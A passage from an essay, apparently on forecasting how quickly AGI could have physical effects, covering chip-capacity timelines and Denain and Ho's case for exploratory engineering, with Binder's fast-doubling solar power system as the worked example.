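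If AGI arrives earlier than expected, there will be fewer factories when it does. In the invented example, suppose it arrives three years early and chip output has been growing 14% a year. Chipmakers would start with about a third less capacity and take 1.4 years longer to reach the target. If chips were still the slowest input, the robots would arrive only about a year and a half earlier. A forecaster who accepts Todd's findings should therefore shift the date of AGI earlier by more than the date of its physical effects.

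### Designs for machines nobody has built

Some forecasts depend on technologies with no factories, suppliers or past sales to examine. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) argue that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but too little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. They find it quite plausible that automating AI research would make AI far better very quickly, but are less sure that such AI could build molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a couple of years.

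They propose exploratory engineering, which means working out a detailed and physically plausible path to a technology before anyone can build it. They would add explicit assumptions about AI, such as how much sooner a technology would arrive if AI systems matched human experts, and how much sooner if those systems also worked a hundred times faster. Binder's fast-growing solar power system is the only public example they know of.

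Denain and Ho reject the complaint that exploratory engineering is "the trick that never works." They cite cases where it did work, though they admit they chose favorable ones. They also argue that it is easier than ordinary forecasting, because it only has to show that something could be built with enough resources, not predict when anyone will build it. It doesn't require knowing exactly what superintelligence would be like, either. If a billion AI systems as good as human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level systems couldn't, smarter ones still might, but the debate could then focus on which extra abilities they would need.

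That is a reasonable defense of the method as a test of what is possible. RAND's results suggest how to turn such a design into a forecast. Binder's solar system could double in about 16 days. If it took twice as much energy to build as planned and generated half as much, errors about as large as those of RAND's worse plants, it would double in roughly two months:

$$16 \times 2 \times 2 = 64\ \text{days}$$

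Doubling every two months is still far faster than doubling every year, so ordinary engineering optimism wouldn't change the conclusion much. Cultured meat had no such margin, since doubling its cost would make it far too expensive for most shoppers. The larger risk for Binder's design is that some part won't work at all. For example, confirming that its battery catalyst lasts long enough would take a year unless researchers found a reliable way to speed up the aging.
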